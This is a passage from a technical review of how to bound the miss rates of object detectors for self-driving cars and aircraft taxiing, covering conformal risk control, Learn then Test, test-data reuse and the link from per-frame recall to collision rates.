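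*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method that divides the inputs into small cells and weights each cell's estimated failure rate by how often inputs from that cell occur in use. The method doesn't need named conditions, but the paper demonstrates it only on simplified cases.

### Who chooses the conditions

The choice of conditions determines which weaknesses a test can reveal. Wiesbrock describes a hypothetical detector that may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit. Yet the detector misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, and at twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock therefore requires the limit to hold for each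 group. A developer who doesn't list skin colour as a condition would not find the problem.

Hüger used a language model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, to suggest dangerous conditions, then reviewed and shortened the list by hand. The initial list included pedestrians at crosswalks, but Hüger dropped this condition because the available signals couldn't identify it reliably. Since a list can depend as much on which conditions are easy to identify as on which are dangerous, a safety argument should record which conditions the developer dropped and why.

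Another approach is to divide conditions according to how the detector performs in them. Wiesbrock recommends dividing them further until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, but accepts that this is hardly possible to do systematically. Becker and colleagues measured how much a small detector's results for vehicles changed between conditions in BDD100K, over a range of score thresholds. Night differed from clear days by 1.77 to 2.36 on their scale. Daytime cloud, rain and snow differed from clear days by 0.41 to 0.50, about as much as two samples of the same condition could differ from each other (up to 0.44). For that detector, separate claims for night and day seem worth making, but one for ordinary daytime rain may not be. However, the label "rainy" covers both drizzle and downpours, so the result doesn't show that heavy rain is harmless.

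Some failures occur in every condition on the list. Suppose 5% of pedestrians in each of 20 conditions wear clothing that blends into the background, and the detector misses 15% of these pedestrians but only 0.2% of the others. The miss rate in each condition is 0.05 × 15% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.94%. All 20 conditions are within the 1% limit, and further testing by weather and time of day would not reveal the group with the 15% miss rate.

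*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) gives a general reason to expect such groups. People describe an ODD by weather, roads and traffic, but a detector receives pixels or laser points, and the two distributions are different. A pedestrian may be hard to detect because of low contrast, which can result from fog, dusk, a dirty lens or a grey coat against a grey wall. Developers can look for these groups by examining what the misses have in common. A group found this way needs a test on new data, because counting the misses that revealed it would exaggerate its miss rate.

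## Choosing the score threshold and reusing test data

A detector or score threshold chosen for its low number of misses looks better than it is, because part of that result was luck that won't carry over to new images.

Suppose a developer trains 20 detectors, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 independent pedestrians. Each detector misses ten on average, with some variation by chance. If the detectors' misses are unrelated, the best of the 20 will typically miss about five. If the developer picks that detector and reports its result from the same test, the reported miss rate will be about 0.5%, half the true value.

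An upper bound on the miss rate doesn't correct for choosing the best of the 20 detectors. The exact 95% bound falls below the true miss rate of 1% about 44% of the time for the best of the 20, compared with about 3% for a detector chosen before the test. The developer can either test the winner on new pedestrians or divide the 5% error probability by 20, which raises the bound for five misses from 1.05% to 1.5%. Real detectors often miss the same difficult people, so their miss counts differ less by chance than in this example, and dividing by 20 is then more cautious than necessary.

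A developer has even more thresholds to choose from than models. The threshold with the best F1 score on a set of images is usually exactly the score of a real pedestrian, who just counts as detected. Similar pedestrians in new images will score on either side of that threshold. Recall measured on the images used to choose the threshold therefore tends to be too high, and an upper bound on the miss rate calculated from them can be too low more often than its confidence level allows.

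### One test set, many versions

A team can also make this mistake gradually, by running every new version on one test set and keeping the changes that reduce the misses. These choices adapt the detector to the test images, even though no test image enters the training data. After enough versions, the miss count can fall while the true miss rate stays the same.

The harm from reusing test images depends on what the developers learn from each test. If they study the missed images and improve the detector on them, they have in effect trained on the test set, and no simple correction will make the bound valid again. The problem is much smaller if someone else keeps the images, reports only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. The team then learns only that each earlier version failed, which gives it nothing to adapt to. In that case, it is enough to divide the 5% by the planned maximum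 number of attempts. With up to 20 attempts and a limit of 0.1%, a version would have to find all of 5,989 pedestrians, instead of all of 2,995 for a single attempt.

Using separate data for selection and for the final test avoids the problem but leaves fewer samples for the test. A developer with 6,000 independent pedestrians who uses half of them for selection has 3,000 left for the test. Even if the detector misses none of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1%, compared with 0.05% for all 6,000.

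Two methods can use the same data both to set the threshold and to support a claim about it. They need calibration data, which are labelled data not used in training.

### Conformal risk control

The first method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. For a limit α on the miss rate and n calibration units, the developer picks the highest threshold for which:

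(n × observed miss rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next, unseen unit as a certain miss. If that unit is pooled with the n calibration units, the method assumes it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. A threshold that keeps the average miss rate over the whole pool within α therefore also keeps the expected miss rate on the next unit within α. The developer doesn't know the next unit's result and so assumes a miss, which can only lower the threshold.

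The rule requires (misses + 1)/(n + 1) to be no more than the limit, where n is the number of units, here pedestrians. With 1,000 pedestrians and a 1% limit, it allows nine misses, because (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%. Even with no misses, the ratio is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 units. With fewer, the developer has to accept every box.

A unit can also be an image, whose miss rate is the share of its objects that the detector misses. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, prefer to use images as units because this can account for how objects in an image interact. But a limit on the average miss rate per image, like one on the average per sequence, does not limit the miss rate over all objects.

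The proof also requires that lowering the threshold never adds a miss. This usually holds for a plain miss count, but it can fail when extra boxes change which box the scoring program pairs with an object. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the average error can then far exceed the limit. Their remedy assigns each unit, at every threshold, its worst result at that threshold or any lower one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) contrasts this with correcting only the average curve, which is less conservative but guarantees the limit only as the sample grows very large.

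### Learn then Test

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) treat each candidate threshold as a claim to test. For each one, the developer calculates the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly α, and accepts the threshold only if this probability is small enough.

The simplest version divides the 5% equally between all the candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a limit of 0.1%, it needs 9,899 pedestrians without a miss. A better version starts at the lowest threshold, where misses are rarest, and moves up until a threshold fails. To accept any threshold that is too high, the developer must first accept the lowest of those, which happens at most 5% of the time, so the 5% doesn't have to be divided. For a 0.1% limit, this version needs 2,995 pedestrians without a miss, the same number as for a single threshold fixed before the test. The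 smaller sample is enough only if the developer fixes the limit, the order and the stopping rule in advance.

The table compares the two methods with the naive rule of using the highest threshold that meets the limit on the calibration data. It assumes 1,000 independent pedestrians with different scores and a limit of 1%.

| Rule for setting the threshold | Misses allowed | Average true miss rate | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1% |
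|---|---|---|---|
| Observed miss rate at most 1% | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Learn then Test, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

Learn then Test can also handle several requirements at once. In the paper's main example, a detector had to meet limits on recall, the fit of its outlines and its class labels, all with 90% confidence. It met all three on COCO, with 3,000 images for calibration and 2,000 for testing, but the guaranteed recall was only 50%.

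### Which promise does a released detector need?

The 46% in the table is consistent with conformal risk control. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the method's guarantee is an average over both the next unit and the calibration data. Some calibration sets lead to thresholds that are too high, but others offset them in the average. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on polyp images with a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels missed. The average share missed over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits probably exceeded the limit.

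A company that releases one detector has one calibration set. If that set happens to be easier than real driving, every car gets a threshold that is too high, and further driving won't average out the error. With a 0.1% limit and the minimum of 999 units, the true miss rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the limit. A safety claim about a single released detector therefore needs the kind of guarantee that Learn then Test provides. Conformal risk control is still a reasonable way to pick a threshold before a separate test.

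Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, defend the average guarantee for systems that warn of danger. They argue that an individual driver will rarely face more than one imminent collision, so it matters little to that driver whether failures cluster. They accept that a company with a large fleet may find this less reassuring. They also say that the stronger guarantee needs far more data, in proportion to 1/α² instead of 1/α, but that comparison relies on the loose Hoeffding bound. At α = 5%, the Hoeffding bound requires 600 dangerous situations without a missed warning, while the exact bound requires 59 and the average guarantee 19. The stronger guarantee therefore needs only about three times as much data when calculated with the exact bound, which seems reasonable for a fleet.

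Luo and colleagues also report that results varied little between random splits of their data. But at a 4% limit on one dataset, the variance of 0.0019 corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the limit itself. Small test sets probably account for part of this variation.

### The price in false alarms

Luo and colleagues' driver warning system forecasts where nearby cars will go and warns if one is likely to come too close. They calibrated it on only 50 to 70 dangerous situations from nuScenes, taking one trajectory from each recorded scene to avoid dependence between trajectories. Averaged over 100 random splits, the share of dangerous situations without a warning stayed within the guaranteed bound, and the false-warning rate was well below 1%.

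A second system, which predicts when a robot will fail to pick up an object, gave more false warnings. It gave them for 4% of successful grasps with a 10% limit on missed failures, and for 11% with a 5% limit. The guarantee holds even for a useless system. When the researchers replaced the system's score with random numbers, it still met the limit but gave false warnings 90% to 95% of the time.

Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, applied a similar method to two small detectors that raise an alarm if they find fire or smoke in an image. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other 8.4%. To limit misses to 5%, they needed thresholds of about 0.28 and 0.42. Sandireddy repeated the calibration on 200 random halves of a 4,306-image test set, with three ways of turning boxes into an alarm. The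 average miss rate met every limit, but false alarms rose steeply:

| Limit on missed images | False alarms on images without fire or smoke |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% to 1.5% |
| 5% | 1.2% to 3.0% |
| 1% | 6.7% to 21.9% |

The limit applied to all images with fire or smoke as a single group. At the 5% limit, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, which was offset by fewer misses on easier images. Smoke often appears before flames, so an early-warning system would fail most often when it is most useful. Learn then Test has the same weakness, so a developer who needs the limit to hold for each kind of object has to calibrate separately for each kind.

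*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* set separate score thresholds for different weather conditions and times of day, using conformal risk control with a limit of 20% on the average share of objects missed per image. On real images of fog, rain, snow and sand, the separate thresholds kept this miss rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the miss rate in fog was 25.1%. At night in BDD100K, meeting the same limit resulted in 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

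Lowering the threshold also can't recover an object if the detector produces no matching box for it. In the same study, this was true of 11% to 18% of objects, so no threshold could have met a 10% limit on missed objects, let alone a 0.1% limit.

### The price in larger boxes

A detector can find an object but draw a box that doesn't fully cover it, and a robot that relies on the box may hit the part left outside. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) therefore calibrated the size of the boxes instead of the score threshold. They created 400 simulated rooms with one to five chairs each. For each room, they calculated the smallest margin they had to add to the boxes to cover all visible chairs from each of 2,000 robot positions. Each room counts as one calibration sample, however many images it supplies.

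They then chose a margin that, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration rooms, is large enough in at least 85% of new rooms. This is the stronger kind of guarantee. If the planner always keeps the robot within the space classified as free, the same guarantee applies to avoiding collisions.

The margin was about 0.73 metres on every side of every box. Some passages in the tests were about 1.8 metres wide, which left the robot only about 0.4 metres. To recover some space, the software combines views as the robot moves and treats a spot as occupied only while every view agrees. The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. A physical four-legged robot then stayed safe in 27 of 30 rooms with real chairs (90%). The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 24%, so the physical trials alone can't confirm the 85%, which depends on the simulated rooms being representative of real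 ones.

Using the worst position in each room mattered. When the team instead calibrated the margin on the average over positions, it came to only 0.02 metres, and the real robot collided in half of the 30 rooms with that margin. Changing the boxes changes the robot's path and therefore where it sees the chairs from, so an average over one set of positions may not apply to the next.

In the same study, the way 400 rooms were split between further training and calibration affected both the margin and the robot's success rate. With 100 rooms for training and 300 for calibration, the margin was 0.68 metres and the robot reached its goal in 89% of tests. An even split reduced the margin to 0.64 metres and raised successes to 94%. With 300 for training and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and successes fell to 76%, because the small calibration set required more caution.

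An 85% guarantee is far below what most vehicles need. Even with the largest margin that any of the 400 rooms required, the same method could have guaranteed at most 98.9%. Much stricter limits require much more data. In *Reactive motion planning with probabilistic safety guarantees* (2020), Chen, Rosolia and colleagues predicted the movements of other cars using a network that scores 17 typical manoeuvres. They set a threshold for each manoeuvre so that the network missed none in the calibration data. With 99% confidence, they could limit missed manoeuvres to 0.19% using 15,946 samples and to 0.039% using 63,786. A single threshold would have given a limit of about 0.03% with the smaller sample, so most of the 0.19% comes from setting 17 thresholds at once. The samples are three-second recordings from one highway, and if many show the same cars, the true bounds are weaker.

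Andéol and colleagues calibrate the score threshold, the size of the boxes and the class labels together. They require developers to set the limit for each part before seeing the calibration data. In their main version, the threshold step only checks that the detector returns enough boxes. If an image has four pedestrians, four boxes around trees would pass this check. The later step would have to enlarge those boxes until they covered the pedestrians.

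Enlarging the boxes can hide a serious fault. For one configuration, Andéol and colleagues reported enlarging the boxes by a factor of 3.87, but *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* repeated the experiment and needed a factor of only 1.30. It traces the difference to software that probably misplaced the boxes when processing several images together. The original results still met their overall limit of 10% because the calibration had enlarged the misplaced boxes until they covered the objects.

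## From missed frames to missed objects and collisions

The right limit on a detector's miss rate depends on how many collisions are tolerable, how often the vehicle meets something it could hit, and how many frames the detector can miss before a collision. Proving that a detector stays within a limit doesn't show that the limit is the right one. An encounter is one approach to one object, which the vehicle sees over many frames, and it is missed if the detector doesn't detect the object in time. Collisions result from missed encounters, but recall is usually calculated over individual frames, and most of the difficulty is in converting between missed frames and missed encounters.

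### From a collision target to a required recall

In the example by Vaicenavicius and colleagues, a car has to brake for stationary objects on a straight road. If every obstacle that the car misses leads to a collision:

collisions per km ≤ obstacles per km × probability of missing an obstacle

Suppose the target is at most one collision in 100,000 km, and the road has at most one obstacle per 100 km. The car may then miss at most one obstacle in 1,000 (0.01 obstacles per km × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ collisions per km), so it must detect at least 99.9% of obstacles. On a road with ten times as many obstacles, the required recall would be 99.99%.

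Both factors are estimates, so each needs its own upper bound. If each bound has 95% confidence, their product is an upper bound with at least 90% confidence, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 10%.

The formula uses the probability of missing an obstacle during the whole approach, but the test data consist of frames. Vaicenavicius and colleagues link the two without assuming that frames are independent. Their car brakes fully as soon as the detector places the object within a set distance in a single frame. It therefore hits the object only if the detector fails in every frame of the last stretch before the braking point, which can't be more likely than failing in any particular one of those frames. If a developer picks one frame at random from that stretch of each approach, the miss rate in the sampled frames is an upper bound on the rate of missed obstacles.

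They use the opposite assumption, full independence, to show that a system is unsafe. Misses in neighbouring frames tend to occur together, so assuming independence underestimates the collision rate. A car whose estimated rate is still above its target should therefore fail. If a detector misses 10% of frames and has four frames in which to detect each obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles if the misses are independent and up to 10% if they aren't.

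For a stricter target of one collision per million km, Vaicenavicius and colleagues allow one obstacle per 1,000 km and one miss per 1,000 obstacles. If the true rates are half these limits, a developer needs 15,922 perception samples and about 26,500 km of driving to count obstacles. These amounts give 90% overall confidence and an 80% chance of establishing each limit, so the chance of establishing both is only about 64% if the data sets are independent. Показing the same target with the same confidence by counting collisions would take 2.3 million km without one, almost 90 times the distance.

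The saving depends on where the 15,922 samples come from. With one obstacle every 2,000 km, a car would have to drive about 32 million km to encounter that many. To avoid that driving, developers would have to place the obstacles themselves, and Vaicenavicius and colleagues suggest that laboratory experiments could supply the data. The measured miss rate would then be for staged obstacles, and a detector that finds boxes in a test hall may still miss a dark tyre on a wet road. Their formula also treats unnecessary braking as harmless, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

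### Why driving alone can't replace the calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The first calculation applies the zero-miss bound to miles instead of objects. All figures use 95% confidence, and the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of success.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
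|---|---|---|---|
| US rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without a failure to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure the same rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving can't show that a car is safe, as measured by deaths, before it goes on sale. They also consider their figures optimistic because the calculations treat the death rate for human drivers as fixed and known, although US deaths per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013.

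One fleet has now driven about the shortest of these distances for deaths. The US company Waymo's driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but it still has too few miles to report on fatal crashes separately. At the US average rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance. The miles also come from an operating taxi service, so they don't help a developer who needs evidence before release.

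A crash record covers the whole vehicle, so it is hard to draw conclusions about the detector from it. Even a record with no crashes would not give the detector's miss rate for pedestrians at night. Some critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing Waymo's cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old or have a distracted driver, mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works.

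Aviation had this problem much earlier, with stricter targets. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that civil transport aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. By the rule of three, showing such a rate through testing would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

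A Bayesian calculation doesn't avoid the problem. As Ladkin (2005) summarises their result, testing can give confidence that software fails less than once in a million hours only if the developer already had that confidence before the test. If a developer starts by giving every failure rate equal weight and then observes t hours without a failure, the chance of no failure in the next s hours is t/(t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of running a further million hours without failure is therefore about 0.1%, and getting a higher figure from the same test would require a prior that gives more weight to low failure rates.

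Bishop reports that people often put the practical limit of testing at about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 hours without a failure. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) gives 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour as the benchmark set by the average human driver in Germany, so even showing that a system matches human drivers is at the limit of practical testing.

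Vaicenavicius and colleagues get around this limit by replacing a target of 10⁻⁶ with the product of two bounds of 10⁻³, each loose enough to test. But the result is only as reliable as the link between the two factors, which is weakest where many frames make up one encounter.

### How a strict target becomes 90% recall

Pai derives a surprisingly low recall from the target of at most 2 missed No Entry signs in 10,000 taxi operations. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the detector has to find a sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot's 3-second reaction time and the braking distance take up about 66 metres of that, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the twelve images the software uses.

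The software confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the detector misses it in seven or more. If the misses are independent and each has probability p:

probability of missing the sign = Σ (from i = 7 to 12) C(12, i) · pⁱ(1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

With p = 10%, the largest term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.000047, and the whole sum is 0.00005, a quarter of the target. The sum reaches the target at p = 12.4%. Pai chooses 10% to leave a margin, so the requirement to find 99.98% of signs becomes a requirement to find them in 90% of images.

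The low figure comes from combining images, and it depends on how developers combine them. An earlier version of the same example, by other researchers, required only five detections out of twelve and allowed a miss rate of 19% per image, based on a Poisson approximation. With Pai's formula, that design misses about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections reduces misses but increases false alerts. Pai leaves false alarms in single images for later work and says the requirements are too optimistic until that work is done.

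To check the 90%, Pai calculates a sample size from Hoeffding's inequality:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets the tolerance ε to 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%, and the probability of error δ to 0.1%. The inequality then requires 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that the inequality is pessimistic and that a normal approximation could give a smaller number. For a miss rate near 10%, where the approximation works well, it gives about 6,800 images.

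### If some signs are always hard to detect

The twelve images show the same sign within about a second, so if the paint has faded or the sun is behind the sign, the detector will probably miss it in most of them.

Suppose the detector never detects 1% of signs and misses each of the others in 9.1% of images. The overall miss rate per image is 0.01 × 100% + 0.99 × 9.1% ≈ 10%, so the detector still meets the requirement. But the software never confirms the 1% of signs that the detector never detects, so the aircraft misses about 1% of all signs, fifty times the target.

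Far fewer such signs would break the target. One sign in 5,000 that the detector never finds uses up the whole allowance of 2 in 10,000. It changes the miss rate per image by at most 0.02 percentage points, well within the 1.2-point tolerance of Pai's test.

Milder dependence is also a serious problem. The next table keeps the average miss rate per image at 10% but lets the rate vary between signs, following a Beta distribution. The correlation ρ between two images of the same sign is the same ρ that determines the design effect.

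| ρ | Share of signs missed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | a quarter |
| 0.02 | 0.044% | 2.2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.81% | 41 times |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | about 360 times |

A correlation of only 0.02 is enough to exceed the target. For images taken a tenth of a second apart, 0.5 seems more realistic.

A developer can bound the share of missed signs without assuming anything about dependence between images. If the detector misses 10% of images, it misses an average of 1.2 out of every twelve. Each missed sign accounts for at least seven missed images, so the share of missed signs can't exceed 1.2/7 = 17%. Guaranteeing the target this way would require a miss rate per image of at most 7/12 × 0.0002, or a recall of 99.988%. The difference between 90% and 99.988% comes entirely from the assumption of independence.

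### Pai's defence of the method

Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series and that the binomial formula's condition of independence "is not met", but argues that the formula serves only to set requirements. Developers must verify the finished system on realistic, correlated sequences, without using the formula. The requirements they must verify include the 90% per-image requirement and the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

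Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, in which the detector is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. Any detector that satisfies the requirements Pai derives from random misses should then meet the target by construction. The detector that never finds 1% of signs is a counterexample if the requirement is recall per image, because it has exactly the required 90% recall but misses fifty times as many signs as the target allows. Another requirement limits the share of misses in a sequence to 18.7%, or two images out of twelve. This can't be a strict limit on every sequence, because even a detector that misses each image independently with 10% probability would exceed it in 11% of sequences.

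The distinction between setting and verifying requirements is sound. A development team can use the 90% figure to judge roughly how good the detector has to be before a larger test is worth the cost. But the figure is not evidence that the aircraft will miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, and a safety case that reported only recall per image would not support that target.

### Testing whole encounters

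To support the target itself, the developer has to run the detector and the confirmation software together on complete approaches and record one result for each. If the software confirms a sign too late for the pilot to stop, that sign counts as missed. The zero-miss formula requires 14,978 encounters without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 2 in 10,000. At two signs per flight, that is about 7,500 flights.

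A system whose true miss rate is half the target would usually fail this test. To give it about an 80% chance of passing, the test would need roughly 97,000 encounters and allow up to 12 misses.

Pai's 26,393 images can't replace this test. At twelve images per sign, they could come from as few as 2,200 signs. Even if the system confirmed all of them, the upper bound on the share of missed signs would be 0.14%, almost seven times the target. Independence requires each image to come from a different sign, and in that case the aircraft would have passed enough signs to test the target directly.

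The encounters have to be independent too, so the test needs many different signs and airports, and a variety of light and weather. Developers can record the approaches once and replay them for later versions of the detector, within the limits on reusing test data.

Collecting 15,000 encounters is feasible because the allowed miss rate is fairly high. Testing a system that is allowed to miss only one object in ten million would take 30 million encounters.

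### Patterns of misses that lead to a crash

The rule of six detections out of twelve is simple because it ignores the order of the misses. That order matters in most cars, because the tracker predicts an object's position through short gaps but not through a long run of misses.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, propose a way to include this in a safety case. Their template, ISCaP (Integration Safety Case for Perception), links the performance of a detector to the crash rate of the car. For each hazard, developers describe a driving situation and the sequences of detection errors that would cause a crash in it. Salay and colleagues call this combination a hazardous misperception pattern. Then:

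crash rate from a pattern = rate of the situation × probability of the errors in that situation × probability of a crash given both

In their worked example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h and processes ten laser scans per second. After nine consecutive misses, the tracker loses the stopped car and the approaching car stops braking. Using calculations and simulation, they find that the shortest dangerous interruption lasts 0.48 seconds, if it begins 19.65 metres from the stopped car and the approaching car accelerates as hard as it can throughout. Rounded up, that is five more frames, so a crash takes at least 14 misses.

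The approach lasts at most 55 frames. Missing the stopped car in 14 frames in a row can cause a crash, even if the detector finds it in all the others and so has a recall of 75%. A detector that misses the car in every second frame has a recall of about 50%, but the tracker never loses the car.

Salay and colleagues simplify the pattern conservatively. They count any 14 misses in the approach, consecutive or not, and assume that each such approach ends in a crash. They then apply a binomial formula to a PointPillars detector they tested on KITTI frames with a car ahead, separating crowded scenes from the rest.

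| | Other scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate per frame | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00115% | 0.206% |
| Share of scenes (upper bound) | 97.3% | 4.3% |

Together, these figures allow about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 metres and report a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. The car covers 1.11 metres per frame, so the probability per kilometre is about 2 in 10,000, or one crash every 5,000 km. Mistaking the published figure for a rate per kilometre would make the car seem about 900 times safer than the calculation shows. The real crash rate could be much lower than calculated, because the assumption of a stopped car at every intersection is pessimistic.

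Almost 90% of the estimated risk comes from the 67 crowded frames, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars there than in the other frames. The upper bound on the miss rate is high because the sample is small, and the binomial formula magnifies the difference. The bound also relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for three misses in 67 frames. The exact bound at the same confidence level is 15.4% instead of 11.0%. Using it raises the probability of 14 misses in a crowded scene from 0.2% to 3.6% and makes the estimated crash rate about 16 times as high. Testing a few hundred more crowded frames would probably have strengthened this safety case more than any improvement to the detector.

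The formula again assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues consider this appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, which the detector is likely to keep missing after the first miss. If one in every 1,000 stopped cars is never detected, perhaps because the car's surface reflects the laser poorly, that alone could lead to one crash in 1,000 approaches, ten times the total they calculate. They suggest a different formula for unusual cars. A developer would then need to know how common such cars are and how often the detector misses them throughout an approach, which again requires testing whole encounters.

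Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, reuse the example with a camera-based detector on BDD100K images. They describe the same tracker, with nine misses to lose the car and five more to cause a crash, but in their calculation they count every hazardous miss in a single frame as a crash. Multiplying a bound of 23% on the error rate by the rate of approaches gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about one crash every two kilometres. This avoids assuming independence, but the result is too pessimistic to be useful. To get a useful figure without that assumption, a developer has to measure how often the dangerous sequences of misses occur.

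### How often a missed hazard causes a collision

In the simple formulas, every missed encounter ends in a collision. In real traffic, the car ahead may speed up again, or the detector may detect it late but still in time to brake hard.

Popov and colleagues include these possibilities in a model of a car that switches at random between fast and slow driving, intersections and open road, and braking and not braking. They take the switching rates from recordings of human drivers. In one set of calculations, the perception system misses each hazard with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and detects it after a short delay, which may be too late. Over 9,100 hours of driving, the probability of a serious accident is about 1 in 1,000, and that of a minor one is 1.2 in 1,000. Both fall by a factor of ten if the system misses only 1 hazard in 10,000.

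In this model, a miss rate of 0.1% gives a combined accident rate of about 2.4 in 10 million hours, some 40 times lower than the human benchmark of 1 in 100,000. That low rate depends on very few overlooked hazards leading to a serious accident. The model counts every need to brake noticeably as a hazard, which happens far more than once an hour. Even at one hazard an hour, the system would overlook about nine in 9,100 hours. A probability of 1 in 1,000 for a serious accident therefore implies that fewer than one in 9,000 overlooked hazards leads to one, whereas Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume that every missed obstacle does.

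The required recall depends directly on the probability that a missed hazard causes a collision. For a fixed accident target, a developer who assumes that one missed hazard in 9,000 causes a collision can accept a miss rate 9,000 times as high as one who assumes that all of them do. Part of the difference is legitimate, because a car braking gently ahead is much less dangerous than an object lying in the lane. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that some of the accident rates in their model may be impossible to measure accurately, so they vary those rates to see how much the results change.

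They also find that a low miss rate can't make up for poor driving decisions. With perfect perception and a driving policy that fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ in every kind of hazard, the probability of a serious accident over 9,100 hours is 1.2%. That is about twelve times the probability with a perfect policy and a perception system that misses 1 hazard in 1,000. In the model, perception failures contribute most to serious accidents during fast driving between intersections, so a miss rate averaged over all hazards could hide the misses that matter most.

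Salay and colleagues suggest estimating the probability of a crash by simulation. Developers would sample approaches at random, insert the dangerous sequences of misses, and count how many approaches end in a crash. Until they have such evidence for the hazards in question, it is safer to assume that every missed encounter ends in a collision, although this may require more recall than the detector can achieve.

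## What test-set recall leaves out about operation

A bound on missed objects or encounters applies to the detector the developer tested and the population that supplied the recordings. In use, the detector operates in conditions that the recordings don't include. It also works alongside other sensors, brakes and a driver, and changes with software updates. Each of these can affect the accident rate far more than the sampling error that the bound covers.

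### Conditions missing from the test data

Recall can fall sharply when the kind of image changes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) reports that one YOLOv8 detector found 64.3% of the people in ordinary COCO photographs, 29.7% in paintings, 24.9% in sketches, 13.2% in cartoons and 9.5% in tattoos. A car doesn't need to detect people in artwork or tattoos, but the figures show how closely recall depends on the kind of image the detector learned from. In images of rain, snow and fog, the detector found 66.1% of people, slightly more than in the ordinary photographs. This doesn't show that bad weather improves recall, because the two sets show different people, and those in the weather images may be larger or less hidden.

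Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on 3,134 real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. Average precision fell by up to 62.9% of its clear-weather value, with the worst fall at night. Extra false alarms also lower average precision, so this fall doesn't measure lost recall alone. Some of the results rest on very few objects. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 22 trucks, so in an average over classes one truck counts as much as about 90 cars.

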